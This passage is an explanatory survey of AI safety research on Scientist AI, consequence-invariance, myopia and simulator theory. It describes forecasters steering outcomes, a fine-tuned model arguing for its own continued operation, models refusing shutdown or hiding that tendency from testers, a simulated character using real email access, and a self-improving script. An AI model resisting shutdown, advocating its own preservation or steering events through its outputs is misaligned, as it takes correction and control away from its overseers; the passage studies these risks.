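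Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The dataset contains statements about the world instead of raw text to continue. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset records that the company made this claim on a certain date, and the predictor must infer separately whether the product is safe. A predictor trained this way should be less likely to adopt the aims of the people whose words it learns from than a model trained to continue their text.

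To define consequence-invariance, Bengio and colleagues divide the facts about each possible world into past and future. The past includes the dataset and everything that might have caused it. The future includes the predictor's own published answers. A *shuffle*, σ, rearranges the possible worlds under two conditions:

- Every world goes to a world with the same past.
- Every event E has the same prior probability after the rearrangement, so P₀(σE) = P₀(E).

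If someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow and nothing else depends on it, exchanging the heads worlds with the tails worlds is a shuffle. If the prior chance of rain is 0.7, exchanging the rainy worlds with the dry ones is not a shuffle, because it would turn an event with probability 0.7 into one with probability 0.3. No shuffle can change anything the past already settles. Many shuffles are still possible, because the design represents all future chance events as fair coin tosses, and a shuffle can reverse any selection of them.

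A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle and every question it can answer in both forms,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

In the coin example, the predictor must give heads and tails the same probability. Similar definitions apply to training. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q answers its shuffled version. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q). A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from σQ to σQ′ is always as probable as a step from Q to Q′.

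The definition for objectives is meant to rule out rewarding a predictor for bringing about a preferred future. Suppose two teams are equally likely to win a match, and publishing a forecast can affect the result. Predictors A and B are equally accurate, but A's forecasts help the red team and B's help the blue team. An objective that scores A higher for helping the red team would score A lower if the teams changed places, so the objective is not invariant. Bengio and colleagues offer this as an informal argument and leave open how their formal condition relates in general to a ban on rewarding predictors for consequences.

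They do prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. The dataset belongs to the past, so a shuffle leaves it unchanged and σDₙ = Dₙ. This gives

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and σDₙ) / P₀(σx and σDₙ)

A shuffle also preserves prior probabilities, so both parts of the fraction stay the same when σ is removed:

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(y and x and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x)

A predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is also consequence-invariant, so consequence invariance does not guarantee accuracy. Accuracy depends on how closely training brings the predictor to the posterior.

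### A walk that follows its forecasts

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the condition with a number, z, that goes up or down by 1 at every step. Before each step, the predictor publishes a probability q that z will go up. The actual probability is then q, except that it never falls below 1/4 or rises above 3/4. Every forecast between those limits is a fixed point, so the predictor could steer z anywhere without ever publishing a wrong probability.

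A model with the goal of bringing z to 5 could publish a forecast of 3/4 whenever z was below 5 and 1/4 whenever z was above 5. Starting from 0, z would reach 5 in an average of ten steps and then stay close to it. Checking the forecasts against the outcomes would reveal nothing wrong, because z would go up three times in four when the forecast was 3/4.

Consequence-invariance rules this out. One of the shuffles is a mirror that exchanges up and down. It reverses the chance events that decide each step and changes every published forecast q to 1 − q. Let b(z) be the amount by which the predictor's forecast at z exceeds 1/2. For the predictor to be invariant under the mirror, it must satisfy

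b(−z) = −b(z)

The rule for reaching 5 has b(3) = 1/4. Since −3 is also below 5, the rule has b(−3) = 1/4 too, but the condition requires b(−3) = −1/4. At z = 0, the rule publishes 3/4, but the condition requires a forecast of exactly 1/2. So an invariant predictor cannot bring z to 5, or to any target other than 0, from both sides.

Invariance prevents a predictor from favoring up over down, but it doesn't prevent the predictor from influencing z. A predictor that always pushes z toward 0 is invariant, because the mirror leaves 0 unchanged. So is one that pushes z toward 5 when z is positive and toward −5 when z is negative. If z started at 0, the second predictor would tend to move it near 5 or −5, with equal chances.

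More symmetries give more protection. In a second version of the example, the possible values of z form a circle, like the hours on a clock, and a random draw after deployment determines where z starts. Every change of starting point then corresponds to a shuffle, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that an invariant predictor cannot drive z to any particular value. They expect similar symmetries wherever the world has a genuine symmetry that language can describe. They do not work out how many symmetries would apply to an actual harm, such as a system escaping human control. That event may have few equally likely counterparts, in which case the condition would offer little protection against it.

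### Who chooses what to publish

The predictor still has to deal with the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues treat publication as an *intervention*, an act that sets a quantity from outside, and write do(Q̃ = q) for publishing the answer q. This differs from learning that someone published q. A reader who sees a newspaper forecast of 0.9 may infer that the campaign was already well run, because the newspaper often knows how campaigns are run. When the newspaper sets its own forecast to 0.9, that act can change only what happens later, such as how many people donate, and is not evidence about the campaign's past.

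In training, the predictor learns to answer questions of the form "what is the chance of success if we publish q?" For the original campaign, the answer is 0.3 + 0.5q. Each question has one correct answer, even if several forecasts would be correct once published. Training must block any signal that would adjust the predictor through the effects of a published answer, as a stop-gradient did for the forecasters in the earlier examples.

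Someone must still decide which forecast to publish, and if there are several fixed points, that choice can largely determine what happens. Scientist AI gives this choice to the *scaffold*, the ordinary program code around the predictor. The scaffold's rules must be explicit and open to audit. For example, it might publish the fixed point with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there is no fixed point, it can publish the forecast that is closest to the probability that would result from publishing it.

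When the rule is in the code, people can read it and object to it, which they could not do if the predictor itself chose among the fixed points. They must still trust the predictor's account of the forecasts they do not publish. The scaffold may also pursue goals and use other AI systems, so a predictor without goals can be part of a system that has them.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor might become dangerous during training, before it reaches the posterior. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of this. The designers first specify a harmful event, H. Before the scaffold publishes an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much publishing it would raise the log-odds of H, compared with publishing nothing. (The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a rise from 1 to 2 per cent adds about 0.7.) If the rise reaches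 a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

A predictor counts as dangerous if the whole guarded system would still raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, judged by the exact posterior. The researchers sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training losses and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
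- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

Let νₜ be the distribution of predictors that training might have produced by step t. The theorem is

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

The proof is short. The probability of a dangerous predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the probability of being in the band multiplied by the fraction of predictors there that are dangerous. That fraction is never more than C_bad · R_shell, and the probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so the sum is also at most C_bad · R_shell. If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous in any band, and training could multiply the fraction by no more than 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.001. If training could multiply it by a million, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

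The theorem is therefore of little use until someone shows that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but do not prove it. They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, where the guardrail should have stepped in at 100 turns with each user. If a predictor had an independent 1 per cent chance of making each mistake, the chance that it would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

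The researchers present that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is small almost entirely because the illustration does. If one predictor in a thousand within a band generally underrated this kind of harm, that single flaw might cause all 10,000 mistakes, and R_shell would be at least 0.001. The researchers require training to include questions about H, so that errors on them raise the loss. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors might be much more common than they expect if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalizes.

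R_shell would also be difficult to measure. It refers to predictors before training, and a network with random parameters almost never predicts well. Ordinary sampling would therefore hardly ever find the accurate predictors needed to estimate what fraction of them are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics to explore such groups. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it.

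Their argument about C_bad relies on consequence-invariance. If training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, it does not directly favor dangerous predictors. It could still favor them by accident if they shared some feature that it did reward, but the researchers expect such accidents to be limited. They propose testing whether information available to the training program, such as the gradients, can be used to distinguish stand-ins for dangerous predictors from other predictors with similar losses. If it can, C_bad may be large.

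Readers who doubt this argument can still use a simpler result. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the exact posterior, so the guarded system should become as safe as one that used the posterior. This result does not cover earlier stages of training, and it assumes that the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. Checking each answer separately is not enough to establish that assumption. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the effects added up, a risk of one in a million would become about 2 per cent.

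### Limits of consequence-invariance

The definition depends heavily on the prior. In the walk, the mirror counts as a shuffle because the prior treats a published forecast of q as just as likely as one of 1 − q. If the prior were instead certain that the published forecasts would follow the rule for bringing z to 5, the posterior would predict exactly that, and the proof that every posterior is invariant would still apply. Bengio and colleagues accept that the condition is only as neutral as the prior, and favor a broad prior that gives simpler explanations more weight. They do not consider that someone might design the prior or the data to steer.

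It would also be hard to tell from a predictor's answers whether it was invariant. To prove a violation, a tester would have to find a shuffle that affected the event being asked about, then show that the predictor answered the two versions of the question differently. A shuffle has to preserve the logic of the whole world, so few of the relevant ones may be as easy to find as a mirror.

The design also does not guarantee that the trained predictor will be invariant. Bengio and colleagues require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but they expect individual predictors, almost certainly including the untrained network, to break invariance by making uneven mistakes. The requirement on training is still strong. A network could easily learn to overrate heads slightly. It would probably have much more trouble learning to overrate heads on some tosses and tails on others in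 a fixed random pattern, although a shuffle can turn one rule into the other. An ordinary training program might therefore favor the first rule. The researchers believe that an objective could be invariant by construction, but they have not yet built one and shown that it works.

Scientist AI is so far a set of requirements without a full implementation. For instance, nobody has finished an algorithm for turning raw text into attributed statements. The predictor would not start from a pretrained language model, so evidence about existing models bears on it only indirectly. In September 2026, Lu and Bengio placed it in a larger safety system, where it would forecast the effects of an agent's proposed actions, such as installing a software patch, before the agent could carry them out. They wrote that the design removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people or acquire influence. If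 developers met the requirements, training would not reward the predictor for doing either. The bound is supposed to show whether the trained predictor would lack such tendencies, but it depends on two quantities nobody has measured.

Developers would also have to meet the requirements across successive models. Under the design, a later dataset may include observed effects of an earlier predictor's answers, as long as they are recorded like any other facts, but developers may not choose among predictors by what happened after release. If a company dropped one predictor because customers disliked its effects and kept another because they liked them, it would bring back the kind of selection that produced steering in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

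### What each definition forbids

| | LCDT | Consequence-invariance |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | The way an agent makes a decision | A predictor's answers, a training objective or a training process |
| What someone must supply | A causal diagram with every agent's decisions marked | A prior, and a division between past and future |
| What it forbids | Choosing an act for its effect on another decision | Treating two futures differently when a shuffle can exchange them |
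| What it leaves possible | Steering through things that are not agents, and harming people as a side effect | Steering toward a target that the shuffles leave in place, and any bias in the prior |

The two definitions give different results for the walk. If z responds to forecasts mechanically, no other agent is involved, so an LCDT agent that wanted z to reach 5 could push it there. If each step were a person's decision, the agent would think its forecasts made no difference and would have no reason to push. Consequence-invariance rules out the target of 5 in both cases, provided the prior is symmetrical, because it doesn't depend on whether an effect passes through an agent.

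Neither definition fully excludes steering to improve accuracy. An honest forecast of 1/2 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while honest forecasts of 1/4 and 3/4 have an expected squared error of about 0.19. An LCDT agent whose only goal was accuracy would therefore keep a mechanical walk at one of the two extremes. A predictor that always pushed z further from 0 would get the same advantage at every value except 0, and would still satisfy the mirror condition because it treats up and down alike. Other shuffles might exclude this predictor. Scientist AI has a more direct safeguard in its separate, informal rule that training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its published answers.

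## Instrumental goals removed, terminal goals left possible

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* claims that a consequence-blind model would have no instrumental reason to accumulate resources, prevent its own shutdown, or pretend to be aligned so that it could defect later. It also claims that the model's behavior would still be unconstrained, because the model could pursue as a terminal goal anything that another system would pursue as a means.

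Daniel, for example, inflates his estimates to raise the value of his shares. Suppose a third forecaster, Maria, adds 10 per cent to every estimate because her first employer taught her to, without considering the effects. She has no instrumental reason to inflate her estimates, but they can move a share price as much as Daniel's.

### Why instrumental reasons drop out

The claim about instrumental reasons rests on three premises:

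1. A system has an instrumental reason to resist shutdown only if staying on would help bring about something it aims at.
2. Such a reason can influence an output only if the system chooses the output at least partly for its effects.
3. A consequence-blind model never chooses an output for its effects.

Instrumental reasons therefore cannot lead a consequence-blind model to resist shutdown, gather resources, or pretend to be aligned.

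The first two premises do little more than define an instrumental reason, and all three are compatible with shutdown getting in the way of what a model is doing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that any goal requiring some period of continued operation is necessarily less fully achieved if the model is shut down early. A consequence-blind model translating a novel will not finish if someone switches it off at chapter three. It may well predict this, but it doesn't choose its next word to prevent it.

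The third premise is the doubtful one for real models, since a myopic training objective does not guarantee a myopic model. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, many researchers expect a model to need non-myopic internal structures to predict the answers to hard problems about achieving goals. The premise also has to hold for every output, because a model that considered the effects of only one output in a thousand might do so just when someone tried to shut it down.

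### Any behavior fits some myopic goal

To prove that consequence-blindness leaves behavior unconstrained, let π be any policy, meaning a rule that gives an output π(x) for every input x, and define the utility function

u(x, a) = 1 if a = π(x), and 0 otherwise

For every input x, u is 1 for the output π(x) and 0 for every other output, so π maximizes u. Because nothing that happens after the output affects u, a system that maximized u would behave exactly as π does, without regard to effects. If π refuses every request to shut down, then a system can refuse every such request without doing so as a means to something else. A language model gives probabilities instead of a single output, but the proof still holds if a stands for the whole set of probabilities.

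Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger had made a similar point two years earlier in *Open Problems with Myopia*. They wrote that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to guarantee that it is safe.

The proof works just as well for a model that always agrees to shut down, or even for a rock. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, which makes it optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident. The paper also discusses a proposal by Orseau and colleagues to call a system an agent if an objective makes its behavior shorter to describe. That standard has trouble with very simple systems, whose behavior is already short to describe, but it identifies the problem with u, which contains a complete copy of π and so neither shortens the description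 of π nor adds any information about it.

Even so, the proof shows only that consequence-blindness alone excludes no behavior, not how likely any behavior is. Suppose a model receives 20 different shutdown requests and either complies with or refuses each one. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of response, only one of which consists entirely of refusals, and the proof supplies a utility function for every pattern.

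Instrumental convergence makes refusal more likely for agents with long-term aims, though the effect may be modest. *The Veto Variable* cites an argument by Gallow that randomly selected desires bias an agent toward such choices but do not guarantee them. Instrumental convergence does not affect a consequence-blind model, so if such a model refuses consistently, there must be a specific cause, such as its training data or a bias in training toward simple rules.

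### Where a habit of refusing could come from

Human writing is an obvious source of terminal goals. Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to predict the next token may learn to imitate human drives, including self-preservation, without anyone intending it.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides some evidence that example answers can be enough. The researchers fine-tuned a model on answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. For example, the reply to "Are you alive?" is that the model is not biologically alive, but that shutdown or replacement would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. A second model then talked to the trained one for up to eight turns about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation.

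In one test, the trained model acted as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user asked several times for a short incident note, not a pitch, but the model still recommended keeping itself available. The judge scored this 8 for clear advocacy without refusal or deception. Training had a weaker effect when the example answers still recommended continuing but removed the model's personal stake. Supervised fine-tuning of this kind rewards a model for matching the example answers, so the model learned to argue for its own survival without being rewarded for surviving.

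Reinforcement learning may strengthen a model's preference for avoiding shutdown. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that models expressed this preference more after additional reinforcement learning from human feedback. But that training rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators, so the finding is only weak evidence about consequence-blind models.

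An AI system that learns what people value from their choices can also mistake means for ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of learning a reward function from choices assumes that people choose only for immediate reward, so in either case the learned function would assign reward to the vegetables themselves.

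To show how much harm confusing means with ends can do, Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that waits in an ordinary state, passes through a means with a reward of −1, reaches an end with a large reward, and then starts again. If the end has a reward of 100 and the wait averages 98 steps, a full cycle averages 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. If the learned reward for the means is wrongly 5 instead of −1, the cycle appears to earn 1.05 per step and staying at the means 5 per step. The agent therefore stays at the means, where its true reward is −1 per step, and never reaches the end. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to this result if the reward at the end is large enough and the wait is long enough.

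Their agent plans for long-run reward, so it is not consequence-blind. But a consequence-blind predictor of human choices has the same incomplete evidence, because a record of what people chose often leaves out why they chose it. If the people in its training data kept power because it was useful, the predictor could learn to expect them to keep power even when it was no use to them.

A habit that ignores effects probably cannot achieve much on its own. Bengio and colleagues suggest that intention has a statistical signature: a system reliably produces an outcome that undirected behavior would almost never reach. A model can refuse a request in one sentence, but keeping a data center running against people who want to close it would take many steps, each responding to what those people had just done. A model that ignores consequences could hardly do that except by predicting the moves of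 someone who was trying to keep the data center running.

### How likely the bad cases are

Xu and Hubinger doubt that unsafe myopic goals will matter much in practice. Their main example is a model whose goal is to do well at gradient descent. Such a model could be myopic and perform well in training, yet still be unsafe. They think training would not produce it, because the goal seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives and because they do not expect gradient descent to find a path to it on which each small step improves performance.

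Commenters on Xu and Hubinger's essay were less optimistic. One thought that rewarding myopic behavior was unlikely to produce a myopic agent, at least until researchers better understand which solutions training favors, and that developers would probably have to examine the model's internal workings instead. Others objected to an earlier draft, which used an agent that seeks a person's approval as its example of a myopic agent with desirable safety properties. They doubted that people would approve only safe actions, especially if the agent were much better than people at finding actions that win approval. Xu and Hubinger changed the example to an agent that imitates humans.

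*Open Problems with Myopia* acknowledges that imitation has a similar problem. An imitator might see someone buy paperclips, conclude that humans tend to acquire paperclips, and convert the universe into paperclips. The preference for simple rules that makes "do well at gradient descent" unlikely could also favor a rule that is too simple, such as "never agree to stop".

Neither of the two reasons applies strongly to a habit that is already in the data. Suppose a corpus contains scenes in which someone asks an AI character to shut down, and the character refuses in 3 per cent of them. A model that gives refusal a probability of 0.1 per cent has an average log loss of 0.208 on the choice between complying and refusing. At 1 per cent the loss is 0.148, and at 3 per cent it is 0.135. Each small increase up to 3 per cent lowers the loss, so gradient descent can easily produce a model that sometimes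 refuses.

Since the log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are accurate, training on the invented corpus would also penalize the model for refusing more often than the characters do. But a refusal rate of 3 per cent would still mean about 30,000 refusals in a million requests.

### Changing what refusal achieves

To find out why a system refuses, testers could change what refusing would achieve and see whether the system still refuses. Kenton and colleagues define agents in much the same way, as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. In one of their examples, a mouse on ice heads left or right to look for cheese. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so heading right finds the cheese in 70 per cent of trials. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the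 left, a mouse that learns this will head left.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses a related idea to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends its action to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good once the outcome was guaranteed to follow it. The paper gives the example of a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. If the coffee is certain to arrive anyway, the robot has no reason to resist.

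Suppose there are three robots that refuse to be switched off, that refusing takes a little effort, and that news of any change can reach all of them:

| Why the robot refuses | Someone else will bring the coffee | The off switch no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| To deliver the coffee | Stops refusing | Stops refusing |
| To stay on, as a terminal goal | Keeps refusing | Stops refusing |
| Out of a consequence-blind habit | Keeps refusing | Keeps refusing |

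This is difficult to test in a language model because the model can learn of a change only through its input text. If testers secretly disconnect the switch and repeat the request word for word, a consequence-blind model will refuse as often as before, because only the text affects its answer. But so will any other model with fixed parameters, since it has no information about the change. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about a thermostat. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues often treat a system and the process that created it as a single agent.

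Testers could follow that approach and retrain the model after disconnecting the switch. Retraining on the invented corpus would leave the refusal rate at 3 per cent, because disconnecting the switch doesn't change what the characters in the scenes do. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for staying on, with a small penalty for the effort of refusing, would teach it to stop refusing. Testers would learn more about the training than about the original model from this version of the test.

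The other way to inform the model is to describe the change in the prompt, but imitation can produce the same result as an instrumental goal. Suppose 8,000 of the invented scenes include the statement that refusing would keep the machine running, and the character refuses in 280 of them. The other 2,000 include the statement that the shutdown is automatic and refusing is useless, and the character refuses in 20. An accurate, consequence-blind predictor would give refusal a probability of 3.5 per cent in the first group and 1 per cent in the second. Telling the predictor that refusal is useless would therefore cut its refusals by more than two-thirds, even though it was only predicting that most characters who refuse in order to survive would not do so if refusing couldn't save them.

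Ward and colleagues show that their behavioral test agrees with an agent's own reasons if the agent reliably makes the best choice for its goals and adapts its behavior only to gain utility. The second condition excludes an imitator, which adapts because the text it is predicting would be different.

The size of the change may be more informative than its direction. If a model trained on the invented corpus refused 20 per cent of the time when refusal would work and 1 per cent when it wouldn't, accurate imitation could account for only 3.5 of the 20 points. Testers would need many runs. With 1,000 runs for each prompt, the accurate predictor should refuse about 35 times when refusal would work and 10 times when it wouldn't, which is a clear difference. With 100 runs for each, it should refuse only three or four times and one time, too few to show a clear difference. For a real model, testers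 would also need to know how often characters refuse in similar passages of its training text, and nobody has that figure.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS* discusses the same problem for the prisoner's dilemma test that Krueger and colleagues devised. A language model might cooperate with its future self only because it was imitating goal-directed people. The game could be explained in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording, so the post favors fine-tuning the model in the game with reinforcement learning that counts only the present reward. If the model still cooperated, that would be fairly strong evidence, according to the post, that it was malign. However, a malign model might recognize the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data.

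A reader called imitation a central obstacle to such tests and suggested looking for behavior that appears across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. Another suggestion was to test models on material far from their training data, perhaps in a carefully chosen invented language. This would help only if the model stopped imitating there. A model that learned the language well enough to understand a shutdown request might also imitate how characters respond to one.

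### Whether such a habit is a goal

The table also shows a problem with the claim that a consequence-blind model could pursue any instrumental goal as a terminal one. A robot that wants to stay on for its own sake must still choose actions by how they affect whether it stays on, so it is not consequence-blind. A consequence-blind model can have refusing as a terminal goal, but not staying on. The proof also covers only refusing, because u scores that act rather than whether the robot is on.

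People can have goals of this kind. Someone may refuse to tell a lie even if it would prevent five other people from lying. Her terminal goal, if that is the right term, is not to lie herself, rather than to minimize the total number of lies. She may also plan around her rule, for example by turning down a job that would require her to lie. A consequence-blind model could not choose an output because it would help the model follow a rule later, so its habit is less like an ordinary goal than her rule is.

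The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers one test of whether a system has a goal. As Kenton and colleagues summarize his view, an agent is something whose behavior we can usefully understand as an attempt to achieve an objective. If we say that a consequence-blind refuser "wants to survive", we would expect it to stop refusing when refusal is useless, and to find another way to stay on when refusal fails. Both predictions would be wrong unless it were imitating someone who did those things. It is more accurate to say that the model is disposed to refuse, just as Maria is disposed to add 10 per cent.

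*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* describes a small model that had to choose between "KEEP" and "STOP" in imaginary shutdown scenarios. The paper treats a preference for "KEEP" as resembling self-preservation, but not as proof that the model has an objective, motive or intention to preserve itself.

A refusal can do the same damage whether or not it serves a goal, but a model with the goal of surviving might also hide its refusals during testing to avoid being retrained. A consequence-blind model has no reason to do this. Developers who discovered its tendency to refuse could train it to comply without expecting resistance, unless it had also learned from its data to imitate characters who hide such tendencies.

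## Whether the model or the characters it simulates are myopic

If a model that ignores the effects of its outputs has learned to imitate characters who scheme, the text it produces will contain their schemes. Whether the source of that text is myopic depends on whether "source" means the model or the character whose words it predicts.

The usual terms for distinguishing the model from the characters it simulates come from a September 2022 essay. It calls the trained predictive model a *simulator*, a rule that continues any sequence. It calls the characters and processes that appear in the sequences *simulacra* (singular *simulacrum*). Writers often call this account simulator theory.

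### The rule and what it produces

The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics. A student who fails an exam and a student who passes it both obey those laws, so we attribute the failure to the student rather than to the laws. Conway's Game of Life is another example. Its fixed rule switches each cell of a grid on or off according to the state of the neighboring cells. Some patterns, known as gliders, travel across the grid in a particular direction, although the rule itself has no direction of travel.

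The text so far corresponds to the arrangement of matter, and the language model corresponds to the physical law that determines what is likely to come next. In one rollout, the same model can write the lines of two characters who want opposite things and the scene in which one of them dies.

The comparison is loose because a complete physical state determines what happens next, as far as anything does, while a page of text leaves out most of what led its author to the next word. The model has to infer from the page who is writing, when and for whom, so a prompt narrows the range of possible characters but often leaves more than one.

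The essay's main claim about goals is the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, and with any degree of skill up to a limit set by the model's own ability. This follows from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis if agents can be predicted at all. There is no lower limit on skill, because a stronger predictor is no worse at predicting a beginner's mistakes. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think the thesis is basically right. The thesis assumes that the model's objective is prediction, which a low loss on fixed data cannot confirm.

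Some readers reject the word "simulator". Suppose a web page gives the product of two large primes and then the primes. The author multiplied the primes to get the product, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and would have to factor it to predict the primes. Retracing the author's thoughts would not help. One critic concluded that models mostly just solve whatever problem they must to predict the next token, and that their myopic training objective explains more about them than the idea of simulation does.

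Defenders replied that the model simulates the text, and that the theory does not claim it reconstructs the author's mind. The critic thought this made the word "simulate" too broad, since it would also apply to AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. One defender pointed out that AlphaZero can't be given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and made to continue in his style. Simulating text is enough for the question about myopia, which requires only that one model can continue the text of characters with different aims.

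### Myopia at each level

The 2022 essay lists "Is GPT myopic?" among the questions that have no single answer until one says which level is meant. The answers can differ for each of the properties that people call myopia:

| | A pretrained model | A patient schemer in its text | An impulsive character in its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it represent the future? | Yes, where this helps to predict the next token | Yes | Hardly |
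| Does it give up something now for something later? | Only in how it divides its internal capacity | Yes | No |
| Does it choose what to do for the effects? | Not if it is consequence-blind | Yes | Sometimes, if the effect is immediate |

Suppose a model is continuing a novel about Agnes, a minister who plans to replace the prime minister. The model gives a high probability to her sitting quietly through a humiliating meeting, because patient schemers in novels do that. Agnes accepts the humiliation now to gain power later, but the model doesn't choose its predictions to help her gain it. If the user adds a sentence in which the police arrest her, the model will predict a scene in a cell as readily as it would have predicted her victory.

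One might still suppose that behind all the characters there is an agent that wants to predict text well. According to the 2022 essay, we should expect such an agent to do three things:

- make its own task easier, for example by writing predictable text;
- improve itself as a predictor whenever it has the chance;
- prevent people from shutting it down, since it cannot predict anything while it is off.

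These are much the same as the convergent goals Bostrom expects of agents in general. According to the essay, they would be surprising in a pretrained model, because pretraining does not reward steering.

Models can appear to do the first of these. Hubinger and colleagues mention that davinci, an OpenAI model that was only pretrained, tends to repeat itself and recite memorized passages at "temperature zero", a setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. Repetitive text is very easy to predict. But this setting discards every less likely token, so it can produce loops whatever the model is optimizing for. A fair test would sample tokens according to the model's probabilities and, as with the rhyming couplets, compare those probabilities with the frequencies in human text.

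The argument also applies only to an agent that wants accuracy. According to a footnote in the essay, if training did give a model preferences about the consequences of its outputs, these might have nothing to do with predicting text. A model with other preferences would have no particular reason to seek text that is easier to predict, although it could still have a reason to avoid shutdown.

### A character with tools

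Nothing Agnes does leaves the page. Now suppose that developers give a pretrained model a document that reads like the work log of Harold, who manages a warehouse. They add a program that sends any email in the log to its real addressee and pastes the replies into the text. The log might continue as follows:

1. It opens with the owners' announcement that they will close the warehouse in June. It describes Harold as patient and determined to keep his job.
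2. The model gives a probability of 0.5 to an email asking customers for support, 0.3 to an email asking the owners for a meeting, and 0.2 to Harold giving up. These are its estimates of how often such a log would continue in each way.
3. The software draws the first option and sends the email to real customers.
4. Two customers reply, and the software adds their replies to the log.
5. The model predicts what Harold would do with two friendly customers. In the continuation that the software draws, he offers them long contracts with a large penalty if the warehouse closes.

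By June, the owners cannot afford to close. Harold chose each step for its effect on the owners, but the model only predicted how the log would continue. If the log had described a manager looking forward to his redundancy pay, the same model would have written emails that hastened the closure.

How often such a plan succeeds depends on how consistently the model stays in character. If the plan takes 40 entries, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being what a determined Harold would write, all 40 will be right in about 13 per cent of rollouts. At 99 per cent, the figure is 67 per cent. The real chance would probably be higher, because a patient person notices and repairs mistakes, and an accurate model would predict the repairs. Harold therefore becomes more dangerous as the model gets better at prediction, although the model's own aims, if it has any, stay the same.

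The 2022 essay notes that a simulated character who knew what was happening might try to control the model's prompt. Similarly, if Harold learned from an email that the developers were about to stop the program, he could write to them and argue against it.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story and commentary by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, describes a more extreme case. A user asks a language model, which has no wants and no memory between calls, for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. The model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short script that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run the code.

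The user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed. (The printed version misspells a variable, so each request for code would leave out the idea the code was supposed to implement.) It might have placed some unwanted orders. Or its calls to the model might have produced better scripts, which also called the model, until the whole collection of programs was coordinating and improving itself.

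Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from how good the model's answers are, and that agents are merely a tool that very good answers tend to use. The story does show how an agent can form around a model that is not itself an agent. But it does not distinguish between answers that are accurate predictions and answers that get results. A model that is excellent at prediction would give the script only as often as such conversations contain one, and most helpful assistants would probably just name another shop. The model would give the answer that gets the most paperclips only if something had selected its answers for getting results, or if the prompt made it likely that an extremely able character was speaking. The model in the story has had some tuning with human raters, so it is not a pure predictor.

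A reader commenting on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* said it is clearly false that agency and optimization power are independent. Someone replying to another reader argued that agency is mainly a way of using power that comes from elsewhere. The script is some evidence for both views. Its few lines contain hardly any intelligence, but a loop that tries something, reads the result and tries again can do things that no single answer could, so some of the power comes from the loop.

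Veedrac also concedes that the model was not following a rule without regard to results. To write the script, it had to represent what the program would do and how that was relevant to the text it needed to produce. A consequence-blind model may also represent these things to predict what a helpful adviser would write.

### Where the far-sighted reasoning happens

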